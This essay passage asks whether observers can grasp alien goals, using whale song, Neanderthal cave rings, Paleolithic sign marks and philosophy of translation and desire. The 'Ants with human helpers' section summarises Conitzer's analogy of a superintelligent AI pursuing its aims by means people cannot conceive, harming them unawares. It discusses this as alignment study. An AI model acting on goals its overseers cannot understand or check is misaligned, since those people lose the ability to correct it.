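Arnon and colleagues argue that patterns like those in whale song make a sequence easier to learn, so any behaviour that individuals learn from one another may acquire them over the generations. Whale song could therefore have these patterns even if whales aren't saying things to one another. Experiments on people support this explanation. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, people played a memory game with meaningless sequences, each of which passed from one person to the next. The sequences came to have recurring parts, a few very common and many rare, but the parts still meant nothing.

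*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* describes a similar result for another regularity of language, the tendency of common words to be short. In human languages, the correlation between a word's length and its frequency is normally around −0.3. In the experiment it averaged −0.31, even though nobody was communicating anything.

*Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (Youngblood, 2024) had already reported strong evidence for Zipf's law in a small songbird when some members of the whale team wrote on EarthSky that researchers had never before found it in a species other than humans. The humpback's song may still have a meaning, but the statistics reflect how whales learn the song and would probably look much the same if it had none.

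### What the song is for and what the singer wants

Some biologists think males sing to attract females, mainly because the singers are male and sing mostly on the breeding grounds. Others think the song helps males deal with one another, for instance by letting rivals settle who gives way, and they point to interactions between singers and other males. Rivals also meet on the breeding grounds in the breeding season, so the time and place of the singing fit both explanations, and the song could easily serve both purposes.

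*Subarctic singers* describes well-structured whale songs from a feeding ground off Iceland in winter, which challenges the idea that males sing only where they breed. However, winter is the breeding season, so the singers may have been practising, or courting any females that had also stayed in the north.

Evidence that good singers father more calves would strengthen the case for courtship, but this link is still unproven. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture* notes that testing it would be extremely difficult with humpbacks, because biologists would have to identify individual males, record their songs and find out which calves they fathered.

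Even if biologists proved what effect led natural selection to favour whale song, they would have found only the song's biological function. The whale's motive is what it wants when it sings, which may be different. For example, the function of a reed warbler's feeding behaviour is to raise young warblers, but she will also feed a cuckoo chick. Whatever moves her to feed it, perhaps just the sight of a wide-open beak, doesn't depend on the chick being her own.

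A singing humpback might want to attract a mate, outdo the male next to him, or get a difficult phrase right. Selection could have worked through any of these wants, because each would have kept males singing. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture* says that behavioural experiments cannot currently distinguish a whale finding a song "pretty" from the song attracting females and so leading to offspring. The visitors would have the same trouble if they traced the composition back to courtship calls.

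Biologists sometimes move from function to motive in a single sentence. In a press release from the University of Queensland (2011), a researcher says that the song keeps changing "because the males wish to be novel". Allen compares the singers to teenage boys trying to stand out. The recordings show that males change the song, but this would also happen if each male were trying to copy his neighbours and making small mistakes. A wish to be novel fits the sudden replacement of songs better, though a whale could be attracted to a new song without wishing to be different from anyone.

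Since many goals can fit the same behaviour, more recordings of ordinary singing will not settle why whales sing. Researchers would learn more by checking whether males sing differently when a female arrives, when a rival leaves, or when no other whale can hear them. The last condition would be hard to arrange because the song carries for many kilometres underwater.

### The rings in Bruniquel cave

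Modern humans have difficulty telling what Neanderthals were doing in Bruniquel Cave, in southwest France, just as the Neanderthal in the mathematics department could not tell what modern humans were doing. The cave closed naturally in prehistoric times, and nobody entered it until local cavers dug through its collapsed entrance in 1990. In the largest chamber, 336 metres inside, they found two rings and four piles made of broken stalagmites.

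Jaubert, Verheyden and colleagues (2016), in *Early Neanderthal constructions deep in Bruniquel Cave in southwestern France*, measured two rings built from stalagmites. The larger is 6.7 metres by 4.5 and the smaller about 2.2 metres across. The builders used about 400 pieces, weighing about 2.2 tons in total. Half are middle sections, without root or tip, and their lengths are fairly uniform, averaging 34 centimetres in the larger ring and 30 in the smaller. The pieces were sorted by size and stacked in layers, which the bears that had lived in the cave would not have done.

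The team dated the rings using the slow decay of uranium into thorium. New stalagmite contains a little uranium and hardly any thorium, so the amount of thorium in it shows how long ago it formed. A stalagmite stops growing when somebody breaks it off, so the rings were built after the tips of the pieces formed and before new stalagmites grew on top. The youngest tip was about 177,100 years old and the new growth began about 175,200 years ago, so the builders must have worked between those dates, around 176,500 years ago. Neanderthals were the only humans in Europe at that time.

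The team also found 57 reddened pieces and 66 blackened ones, and magnetic measurements confirmed that fire had heated the most strongly coloured areas. Most of the fires had burned on the structures rather than on the cave floor. Someone had to provide light while others broke, carried and placed the stalagmites, so Jaubert and colleagues infer that the builders had some social organisation.

We can recognise some of the builders' instrumental goals, just as we could with the alien gears. They put short pieces between the layers as supports and leaned others upright against the larger ring, perhaps to keep it from collapsing.

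Jaubert and colleagues mention some kind of ritual, an unknown domestic use, and a refuge as possible purposes, without choosing between them. People seeking refuge might well go deep into a cave, but they would have no obvious need for rings. A domestic use would explain the fires, but Seddon points out in *175,000-year-old Neanderthal stone circle* that there is no evidence anyone lived there.

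Seddon prefers a ritual explanation. He thinks nobody would have doubted that this was a ritual centre if the rings had dated from the Upper Palaeolithic, which began in Europe about 45,000 years ago. He is probably right about how archaeologists would have reacted, but that only shows which explanation they already consider likely when the builders are modern humans. The comparison is also weak in the most important respect, because Upper Palaeolithic people went into caves to paint, engrave and sculpt, and built almost nothing there beyond simple hearths. Bruniquel has large structures, and nobody has found any marks on its walls.

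"Ritual" would also be only a broad description of the builders' goal. They might have wanted to honour the dead, improve the hunting or welcome a child into the group, and the rings could look the same in each case.

### Crosses and dots

The remains from the Swabian Jura, in southwest Germany, are younger and far more numerous. Between about 43,000 and 34,000 years ago, modern humans in its caves carved rows of lines, notches, crosses and dots on tools and ivory figurines. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) collected more than 3,000 of these marks from 260 objects and measured how much information such rows could carry.

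One of their measures is entropy, which is low when a row consists mostly of one sign and high when it contains many signs in equal numbers. If p is the share of the row that a given sign takes up, the entropy H is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum has one term for each type of sign. One object has a row of two crosses, a group of eight notches and a group of four. Bentz and Dutkiewicz also count the two breaks between the groups as signs, so the row has 16 signs and an entropy of 1.06 bits per sign. A row of identical notches with no breaks would have an entropy of zero.

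Bentz and Dutkiewicz compared the prehistoric carvings with modern writing and with protocuneiform, the marks on clay tablets that preceded writing in Mesopotamia. Their computer programs could almost always tell the carvings from modern writing, which rarely repeats a sign several times in a row, but could not reliably tell them from the earliest protocuneiform, of about 3500 to 3350 BC. They also found that signs on figurines carried about 15 per cent more information each than signs on tools. They conclude that the carvers had a system of conventional signs, though not writing.

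Koplenig (2026), in *Coding choices and short-sequence artifacts undermine claims of a conventional Paleolithic sign*, disputes even the measurements. He objects to counting the breaks. Without them, the entropy of the row of crosses and notches falls from 1.06 to 0.59, and two-thirds of all the rows repeat a single sign. Many rows are also very short. Koplenig compares estimating the entropy of such a row to working out how a die is loaded from two or three throws. When he replaced the carvings with random throws of a loaded die, in rows of the same lengths, he got the same pattern of resemblance to protocuneiform. The difference between figurines and tools also disappeared once he controlled for the number of signs and the number of different signs in each row.

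These are serious objections, and the resemblance to protocuneiform may well reflect little more than short rows and few kinds of sign. Another of Bentz and Dutkiewicz's findings does not depend on entropy. In their sample, crosses appear on tools and on animal figures such as horses and mammoths, but never on human figures. Dots appear on human figures and cave lions, but never on tools. The carvers could have cut either mark on ivory, so they seem to have followed a custom.

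The carving could have been a decorative custom. Sproat and Núñez, in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, object that Bentz and Dutkiewicz never compared the carvings with marks known to be decorative. They point out that the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns can look like a system of signs on many statistical measures. Bentz and Dutkiewicz had already argued that decoration can also carry information, as calligraphy does. That is true, but it doesn't show that these marks carried any.

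People have proposed many meanings for the marks. The crosses on mammoths and horses might represent fur, count something or stand for a ritual killing. Other marks might be hunting tallies or lunar calendars. Bentz and Dutkiewicz accept that statistics alone cannot decide between these proposals. *Opaque Social Instruments* questions an assumption behind many of them, that prehistoric beads and engravings worked like a code in which each sign stood for something.

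### Missing evidence and missing concepts

The carvers belonged to our species and, as Saarland University's *Signs on Stone Age objects* (2026) notes, probably had much the same mental abilities as we do. If one of them could explain the crosses to us, we would very likely understand. We don't know what the crosses were for because the carvers are dead and left no explanation. Failing to work out the purpose of something is therefore not, by itself, a reason to conclude that its makers had minds unlike ours.

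Scholars can partly read protocuneiform because people in Mesopotamia went on using similar signs for centuries, and later tablets show that many of the signs were numbers. One early tablet has two marks of one kind, five of another and a picture of a vessel. Scholars read it as "some number of vessels of unknown content". The Swabian marks changed little for about 10,000 years and then disappeared, so archaeologists have no later version to compare them with.

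Watching the makers at work can help even more. Acorn woodpeckers in California sometimes drill rows of holes that look like a record of the numbers 12, 13 and 7. We know the holes are for storing acorns, not for recording numbers, because people have seen the birds put acorns in them.

We can understand every purpose that people have proposed for the rings and the carvings. But those people were all modern, so they could hardly have proposed a purpose that modern people cannot conceive. This matters little for the carvers, who were so much like us, but it matters more for Neanderthals.

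The difference between a familiar motive and one humans have no concept of matters most for whales, whose ancestors separated from ours many tens of millions of years ago. A humpback may sing because he wants a mate, or for a pleasure that humans have no concept of. Biologists cannot yet test what he wants, so they would be equally uncertain either way, and their uncertainty does not favor either explanation.

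## Goals that need concepts the observer lacks

The Neanderthal in the mathematics department is an easier case than the humpback, because we know what the mathematicians want and can see why he fails to find out. His failure suggests an argument about us:

1. Nobody can fully state the mathematicians' goal without concepts such as proof.
2. The Neanderthal cannot acquire those concepts.
3. Some possible species stands to humans as the mathematicians stand to him.
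4. Therefore some possible species has goals that humans cannot fully state.

The conclusion follows, but the claim that some species has this relation to us nearly assumes the conclusion. The example makes that claim more believable, because if he has a limit and doesn't know where it is, humans may have one too and be just as unaware of it.

Real Neanderthals may have been able to learn mathematics. The imagined Neanderthal in the department stands for any observer whose capacity to learn has a fixed limit, wherever that limit lies.

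### Ritual and rank

The Neanderthal will not notice a blank where the concept of proof should be. He will probably settle on a goal he already knows.

Suppose the observer decides that the mathematicians are performing a ritual. This fits much of what he sees. People fall silent when somebody goes up to the wall, the marks come in neat rows, and now and then everyone looks pleased at once. But he would expect a ritual to go much the same way each time, and Tuesday's marks are different from Monday's. He then guesses that the behavior is about rank, since the person at the wall talks while the others listen. But one afternoon the youngest person in the room points at a mark, and the head of department stares at it, thanks her, and rubs out a week's work. This doesn't fit his idea of rank either, because leaders in his own band don't thank people for making them undo their work.

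The Neanderthal can explain away evidence against either guess. Perhaps the spirits wanted different marks on Tuesday, or the head of department was giving way to a rising rival. But he cannot add "she found a hole in the proof" to his list, because he has no concept of a proof. The visitors made a similar mistake when they did not consider that the composers might have an audience of the dead, but they could add that hypothesis as soon as somebody thought of it, because they already had the concepts of death and hearing.

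The observer might still work out that something is missing. Suppose two mathematicians in separate rooms look at the same fifty lines of marks, and both cross out the same one. If each had picked a line at random, they would agree only once in fifty times. If they keep agreeing, they are almost certainly applying some standard, and he can't predict its results from anything he knows about food, spirits or leaders. He still wouldn't know what the standard was, or whether he lacked the capacity to learn it or only the training.

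### Nagel's comparison

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar comparison in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), while arguing against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, calls this view the conceivability thesis and explains that it counts things we could learn to think about as conceivable. Someone who has never come across snow may be unable to think about snow falling until somebody shows it to her and teaches her the word, but snow was already conceivable for her in this sense. According to the thesis, nothing exists that only a dramatically better mind than ours could conceive.

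Nagel asks us to imagine people who have a mental age of nine all their lives. We can conceive of things that they never will, including many mathematical truths. Similarly, people whose minds were as far above ours as ours are above that group's might conceive of things that we never will. Nagel thought that denying this possibility seemed, at first sight, "crazily self-important".

Nagel also reconstructed his opponents' argument. To think about what we could never conceive, we have to use very general ideas, such as that of something existing or being true. His opponents claim that these ideas reach no further than our more specific ideas of what might exist or be true, so the notion of something forever beyond us makes no sense. The comparison with nine-year-olds suggests that general ideas do reach further. Someone with that mental age could correctly think, "There are truths about numbers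 that I will never understand."

Edward objects that this only explains why most people find Nagel's view natural, and doesn't answer the reasons some philosophers have for rejecting it. Edward compares it to attacking determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything we do, just by explaining why people find it intuitive that they have free will. The objection is fair. Those reasons are meant to show that the conclusion of the Neanderthal argument is unintelligible, so we need to look at them before relying on the argument.

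Edward also gives his own example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game and one player resigns. The others tell her that his opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how and then show her on the board, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she can follow simpler cases but will never be able to follow this one. In a shorter piece on the same subject, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says the child can follow a mate in two, but the justification for a mate in four is too long for her.

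The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, and the explanation uses no other concepts. So an observer could have every concept needed to describe a goal and still fail to understand the description. If an alien species had a goal whose description was too intricate for any human to follow, we could not understand that goal even if we knew every word.

### A language nobody could translate

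Nagel mainly had Donald Davidson in mind. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that we cannot make sense of the idea of speakers whose ideas are wholly beyond us. Suppose the visitors record the composers' sounds for years and cannot translate any of them. The visitors might say that the composers have an untranslatable language, but they would need some reason to call it a language. Any evidence that nobody could translate the sounds would also be evidence that they were not speech.

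Davidson believes that any language must be translatable into one we know, but he thinks this needs an argument, since otherwise it just makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He points out that speech requires finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who says that perseverance keeps honour bright presents herself as believing exactly that, and we could hardly credit a stranger with such a particular belief unless we could translate her words.

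Finding an interpreter wouldn't help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian. We would have to know that what they were doing was translating, and their saying so might make us wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

The rest of the argument concerns truth. Someone might say that the aliens have a language different from ours if their sentences are largely true but we can't translate them. Davidson replies that we do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language. For each sentence of that language, the theory must yield a statement such as this one:

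"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. If we have no translation of an alien sentence, we have nothing to put on the right, and so, Davidson thinks, we don't know what we mean by calling the sentence true.

This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found a language that has nothing in common with ours. But the Neanderthal is not in that position, because he could learn the mathematicians' words for bread, cold and door in a few weeks. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of a failure to translate some parts of a language when we can translate the rest.

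Davidson's own example of a small breakdown is a friend who looks at a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, which is a different kind of sailing boat. The friend may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We choose the interpretation that leaves him with sensible beliefs. Davidson calls this policy charity and thinks it is unavoidable, because we could not begin to interpret strangers without assuming they are right about most things.

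The Neanderthal could use charity in the same way. He first guesses that "proof" means "a great many examples". Then he hears the mathematicians agree that a pattern has held for every number anyone has tried, but that they have no proof of it. Either they are very unreasonable about examples or the word means something else. If he is charitable, he chooses the second explanation and learns where his understanding fails. (The mathematicians are being reasonable, since one pattern in the prime factors of numbers holds for more than 900 million numbers and then fails.) But he cannot find a better translation among the concepts he has.

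Davidson's argument allows for particular goals that we can't understand, as long as we understand most of the others. But it makes it hard to claim that we have met a species whose goals are *all* beyond us. The visitors have evidence of the composers' minds besides speech, such as bridges that stand up, but this evidence would not justify crediting the composers with a very specific wish that nobody could put into words.

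Edward adds that someone could accept everything Davidson says about translation and still agree with Nagel that some truths are beyond us. We might translate a true statement by superior beings into English word for word and still be unable to understand it, like the child with the mate in four.

### Superintelligent Martians

The philosopher Timothy Williamson challenged this view of translation in 1987 with a thought experiment. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) describes it and tries to answer it. Williamson thinks it very likely that cats can have some simple thoughts but that their brains will never let them think about complex numbers. Humans merely happen to be the most intelligent animals around, and creatures could evolve whose thoughts were as closed to us as ours are to cats. He imagines such Martians, who also speak English and tell us that it has equivalents only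 for the duller expressions in their own language.

The Martians' report is better evidence than the Saturnian's because we can check their English against everyday things. If they are reliable about the weather and the price of bread, we have some reason to believe them about their own language.

Mantykoski replies that Williamson has confused intelligence, which comes in degrees, with rationality, which a creature either has or lacks. Rationality here means the grasp of truth and error that lets a creature see how one statement bears on another. Every language user has it and cats do not, so cats, humans and Martians do not belong on a single scale. The Martians are only cleverer than we are. They might have concepts that we could never master in practice, just as most people will never follow a research article on quantum chromodynamics. But they could coin English words for these concepts,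 and their language would then be a very hard dialect of English.

This reply relies on Davidson's further claim that animals without language have no thoughts at all, which many people who study animals would dispute. Mantykoski also says that humans could learn Martian in principle, but accepts that some people may be biologically unable ever to grasp certain concepts. If humans as a whole were like that with Martian concepts, we could never understand them, even if Martian were learnable in principle.

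Williamson had foreseen the suggestion that we could leave these concepts to the experts. A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because she knows that an elm is a kind of tree and that other people can identify one. Williamson thinks a Martian concept would be more like "Hausdorff space", a term from an abstract branch of mathematics that means nothing to most people. Mantykoski agrees but answers that "Hausdorff space" is still part of English. Similarly, the Neanderthal could learn to say "she wants a proof", and what he said would be true. But he would be borrowing a word from people who understand it, and stating her goal in the sense used here requires him to have the concepts himself.

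Lacking a sense is a smaller obstacle. Mantykoski imagines a community of colour-blind people who use one word, "gred", for both red and green. They would eventually accept that red and green were different, because people with full colour vision would keep finding strawberries that the colour-blind people had missed. If the composers judge their work by qualities that human ears can't hear, the visitors can build instruments to detect them. The visitors might never learn what the work sounds like to a composer, but they could describe what the composers are listening for.

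Mantykoski also considers the possibility that the Martians have something as far beyond language as language is beyond a cat's ways of communicating. This "superlanguage" would not be a language and would not involve truth, so it would not count against Davidson's argument. But if the Martians used it to decide what to live for, the human visitors still could not follow the decision.

### Untaught or unteachable

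If a Neanderthal spent a month in a mathematics department and left without understanding what a proof is, we couldn't tell whether he was incapable of learning it or had never had a teacher. A clever adult from a society without writing might also leave after a month with no idea what a proof was, yet her granddaughter might become a professor.

Vinding (2020) suggests in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans probably had roughly the same potential as we do to learn science and mathematics, but nobody around them could teach them these subjects. If the Neanderthal had that potential too, the premise that he cannot acquire the concepts is false.

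The mathematicians could test whether he is able to understand by trying to teach him. Success would show that he is, but failure might only mean that they taught badly or started too late in his life. Repeated failures with better teachers would make a fixed limit more probable without proving it. A species much cleverer than humans might also be much better at teaching, if it wanted to be, so we might understand more of it than a comparison of abilities would suggest.

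Some philosophers think that no amount of teaching could remove certain limits on understanding. Colin McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that humans are "cognitively closed" to a way of thinking radically unlike ours, meaning that our concepts do not let us conceive of it. To think about someone's concept of red, he says, we must have that concept ourselves. In his view, if we can think about an alien's concepts, we share them, and they are not really alien. Otherwise we can only refer to them as "whatever concepts it has", with no idea what we are talking about.

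McGinn accepts that such minds may exist, so his argument is compatible with some goals being beyond us, but it rules out a clear example of one. Pointing is sometimes more informative than he suggests, though. The Neanderthal can think of "whatever makes them all cross out the same line". That description picks out something real, and he can use it to make predictions even though he still lacks the concept of proof.

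McGinn himself thinks a person's concepts come mainly from their genes and a fixed objective world, so they differ little between people. Aliens would share our world but not our genes. On his view, then, we have less reason to expect to share the composers' concepts than those of another human culture.

The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. In his view, once a mind can create and follow explanations, other minds can surpass it only in speed and memory, and humans can increase both with paper and computers.

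In the chess example, suppose the losing player has thirty legal replies at every turn. To confirm a mate in two, the child has to check thirty lines of play. To confirm a mate in four, she has to check 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000. With a notebook and a minute for each line, she could do this in 450 hours, so paper removes the limit that length put on what she could check. But she might finish, know for certain that the mate was unavoidable, and still not see why. A strong player would see why by noticing that the king has no square to escape to.

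A defender of Deutsch could say that the strong player's idea is another explanation, which the child could learn too. That may be right, but nobody knows whether every important idea can be broken into pieces small enough for a human mind. We have no example of one that can't, but we shouldn't expect to have one, since any idea we can explain to each other is one that some human has understood.

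Vinding also disputes the claim that another species could be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond that of less capable animals. He grants that chimpanzees cannot understand human science or politics, but he thinks this kind of gap can arise only once, because it arose when humans gained a symbolic language that can represent complex ideas. A cleverer species can improve on our theories, but it cannot repeat the step from no theories to some. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general, so Hanson expects us to understand much about minds far more capable than ours.

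Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a civilisation that has turned its whole solar system into a computer. Naam says we could still use physics to work out how much it could compute, and game theory to describe how its parts would compete for resources.

These are real predictions, but of the same kind as the visitors' predictions about the composers' turbines. We can know how much a machine the size of a solar system can compute without knowing what it is computing or why anyone wants the answer. Hanson and Naam give good reasons to expect that we could understand how an alien mind worked and what limits it faced, but weaker reasons to expect that we could state its final goal.

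The step to language also may not have been the last of its kind. A chimpanzee could not have foreseen it, and we would not be able to foresee a further step if there were one, so our failure to imagine one is weak evidence that none exists.

Vinding also argues that human ability covers a wide range. On the usual rating scale for chess, an early beginner scores about 300 and the best player in history has reached 2,882. Vinding cites estimates of around 3,600 for perfect play, so the gap between the beginner and the best player is more than three times the gap between the best player and perfect play. He admits that chess is only one limited example. It is a particularly poor example for goals, because beginners, champions and computers are all trying to checkmate the king.

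### Ants with human helpers

Humans have little practice being the less capable side. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to give them some by imagining the memoirs of humans who work for ants. He is writing about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and he worries that a superintelligent system would have options no human could have thought of. Since humans cannot give examples of those, he describes options that ants could not have thought of.

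In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside colonies, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before the humans can spear it, which saddens them. The ants cannot understand what is happening, and no one could explain it to them, because they cannot conceive of an anteater farm.

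In another, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many colonies.

Unlike these ants, the Neanderthal understands much of what the mathematicians do from day to day but cannot state what it is for. The humans in the memoirs want something that involves anteaters and ants, which are part of the ants' own world, but they pursue it by means that lie outside that world. Similarly, even if an alien species' final goal were simply to survive, the things it did to survive might depend on dangers we had never heard of, and we might look for some exotic purpose behind them.

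The last memoir describes the problem from the side of the more capable species. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster than normal. The members disagree about this and have given up asking the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be the ants we know.

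A great difference in ability might make it hard for each species to understand the other. The Council knows a great deal about ants, but it still can't find out what they would think of a spaceship. A more advanced species might have the same difficulty understanding us.

Humans may not be as far below any species as ants are below humans. Conitzer considers the possibility that, with language, culture and some help from machines, people could keep learning until they could contribute usefully to a superintelligent system's decisions. This would require that nothing significant be permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively a century after it was developed. This is weak evidence of a fixed limit, since physicists can state the theory and make extremely accurate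 predictions with it, but it does show that people can be very good at predicting something they find baffling.

### Thin descriptions and a test

Understanding can also be partial. Suppose a mathematician draws dots in the sand and tells the Neanderthal, "We look for patterns that never fail." The Neanderthal knows about patterns from tracks and seasons, and has probably seen some fail. He can now say that the mathematicians seek truths about patterns. This description is imprecise, because it also fits other pursuits, such as astronomy and some kinds of fortune-telling. But it is true, and he no longer has to believe that they are after food or rank.

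People debating whether a superintelligent AI could explain its goals to humans have proposed a way to measure how much a listener learns from such an explanation. After explaining its goal, the agent describes several possible futures and asks the listener to rank them by the agent's preferences. If the listener ranks them more accurately than he could have before the explanation, he has learned something about the goal, even if he can't state it and would describe everything in different words.

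The mathematicians could give the Neanderthal four futures, all in words he knows:

- They find out why a certain pattern can never fail, and nobody else hears of it.
- They find out why it can never fail in half of all cases.
- They see it hold in a million more cases but never find out why.
- They get plenty of food and high rank, and stop work for good.

Suppose that this is also their order of preference. Before the explanation, he believes that they want food and rank, so he puts the last future first and gets three of the six pairs wrong. If he guesses about the other three, he will get 1.5 right on average. After the explanation, he moves the last future to the bottom and the first to the top, and gets five pairs right. His one mistake is to put a million more cases above knowing why in half of them, since a hunter would be delighted with a million successes. He lacks the concept of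 a proof, which he would need to see why a mathematician might prefer half a proof to a million examples.

The result depends heavily on which futures the agent chooses. If every list includes one in which the mathematicians starve, the Neanderthal will always get some pairs right without any explanation. He might also improve by memorising earlier answers, so a good test would use kinds of futures he had not seen. The test would measure how well he could predict the answers, not whether he saw the point of the work.

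The test is also difficult to use on aliens because the agent has to describe the futures in words the listener understands. Two futures might differ only in a way the listener has no concept of, and that difference might matter more to the agent than anything else on the list. To the Neanderthal, a sound proof and one with a subtle mistake would both look like a wall of marks with a crowd of happy people in front of it. The mathematicians would have to leave that pair out of the test or give him the same description for both.

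## Knowing what is wanted without seeing why

The Neanderthal cannot see the point of mathematics, and he also cannot fully state what the mathematicians want. To separate the two problems, suppose that the visitors have learned the composers' language and that the composers explain their goal completely. Every section of the work must have a prime number of parts, no two sections may be alike, and the work must never stop growing. The visitors can check whether a section follows these rules and could write one that does. When the visitors ask what is good about such a work, the composers are puzzled and give no reason beyond the work itself.

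### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe has a test for anyone who thinks that people can want absolutely anything. He should go up to somebody and say, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for. If he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and sees nothing good about it, Anscombe thinks he has stopped making sense. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, quotes her complaint that "we want to know what the having amounts to". The man could easily have satisfied her by saying that the smell of mud reminded him of the river he grew up beside, because we would then know what he saw in it.

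*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes both parts of Anscombe's demand. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and this good must really be "one of the many forms of good". He can be wrong about whether the mud smells, but the kind of good he hopes to get from it, such as a pleasant smell, must be a real one.

The second part is hard to apply to aliens because nobody has a complete list of the forms of good. Suppose a composer says a section is good because it is "velt", but the visitors find nothing in velt sections that they would call beautiful, pleasant or useful. She meets the first part of the demand because she can say what she sees in the section, but the visitors cannot tell whether she meets the second. If they judge her by a human list, she may fail only because she isn't human.

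Lenman thinks Anscombe confuses two ways of failing to understand what somebody wants. If a man in a restaurant says he wants a fish, he wants to eat one, and if he says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand, he wants to catch one. We supply the missing verb because we know what people do with fish. People don't usually do anything with saucers of mud, so if a man says he wants one, we can't tell what he wants to happen. But he can explain that he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands. Then we know exactly what he wants, which Lenman says is precisely why we may conclude that he is weird.

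Lenman is right that the longer sentence makes sense. We can state the man's goal and still not see its point. His fish example also shows that the visitors will need the composers to spell out their wants in far more detail than a human would. If a composer says she wants a fish, she may want to eat it, marry it or hang it from the ceiling.

Frey (2023) reports that many philosophers reject Anscombe's demand because they think people very often do things intentionally without seeing anything good in them. Continuing to pick at a scab may be an example.

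### The man who turns on radios

In an essay published in 1993, after his death, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw. He wouldn't want to hear anything, not even music or the news. Quinn concluded that this state might explain what caused him to turn on a radio but would give him no reason to do it.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree and go further. They point out that the radio man's behaviour is not a reflex, since he goes into a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. Even so, they argue that he doesn't want the radios on. He never finds the thought of turning one on attractive, and if he asked himself why he was wasting his time, he would find nothing in its favour. They hold that a person has a reason to do something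 only if he could rationally conclude, on reflection, that he has one. The radio man could not, so he has no reason to turn on radios. They also hold that a real desire always gives a person some reason to act, so he has no desire to turn them on either.

Many philosophers in Hume's tradition would say that he does want the radios on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting something is being disposed to act to bring it about. A common version adds that the agent must be disposed to do whatever it believes will bring the thing about. Otherwise, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. The entry also describes a puzzle for philosophers who think that wanting something means seeing it as good. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it probably has no idea of goodness. If rats can want things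 without that idea, perhaps people can too.

Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, thinks the radio man puzzles us only because he acts for the sake of the action itself. People sometimes do this too, as when they follow a bird's flight for no further purpose. Pineda-Oliva then changes the story so that a demon gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. When he enters a quiet room, he turns on the radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, and sings loudly. Pineda-Oliva expects us to accept that this man wants noise.

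We probably would, but perhaps only because we assume that he enjoys noise, just as we assume that the birdwatcher enjoys watching. If noise gave him no satisfaction and silence never bothered him, he would be almost as puzzling as the radio man. Still, the example shows that we more readily attribute a goal to somebody who has several ways of reaching it.

The Humean answer is enough for predicting what an agent will do. Radio men would turn on radios whether or not philosophers agreed that they wanted to. An alien species could organise its whole civilisation around a goal without meeting Anscombe's demand. Her demand matters more when we ask whether the goal has a point that we are failing to see. If the composers are like the radio man as Smithies and Weiss describe him, their goal has no point for the visitors to see.

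The visitors can find out something about this from what else the composers want. Lenman argues that we learn little about reasons by studying one desire in isolation. He describes a man who turns on a radio because he expects to enjoy the music, knows that he may regret a life without pleasure, and believes that people dislike those who never have any fun. Each part of this explanation mentions something else the man wants, yet together they make his action perfectly sensible. Lenman thinks our idea of what is good about things comes from stable patterns of wanting like this one.

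The composers may have such a pattern, unlike Quinn's man, who never argues about whether a radio is worth turning on. Perhaps they grieve when a flood destroys a section, argue for days about whether a new one is velt, and sometimes change their minds. They may forgive a lazy neighbour almost anything because he once wrote a fine section. This would be good evidence that the composers see something in their work, though it wouldn't tell the visitors what "velt" means.

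### The lion and the oracle

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On a common reading, he meant that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in, and we do not share a lion's life. Davidson, who doubted that we could recognise a language we could not translate, might have asked why we should call the lion's noises talking. The remark also seems too strong. We would surely understand a lion who said there was a zebra by the river, though perhaps not one who said that eating it today would be improper.

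The philosopher Peter Winch applied similar ideas to human societies in his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society". His main example was the Azande of central Africa, whose magic the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in 1937. To find out whether a neighbour was bewitching them, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and watched whether it died. Winch objected to dismissing this as bad science, because Europeans have no category like Zande magic. According to *Synopsis of Winch*, he thought it was up to us to extend our understanding to include it rather than force it into our own division between science and everything else.

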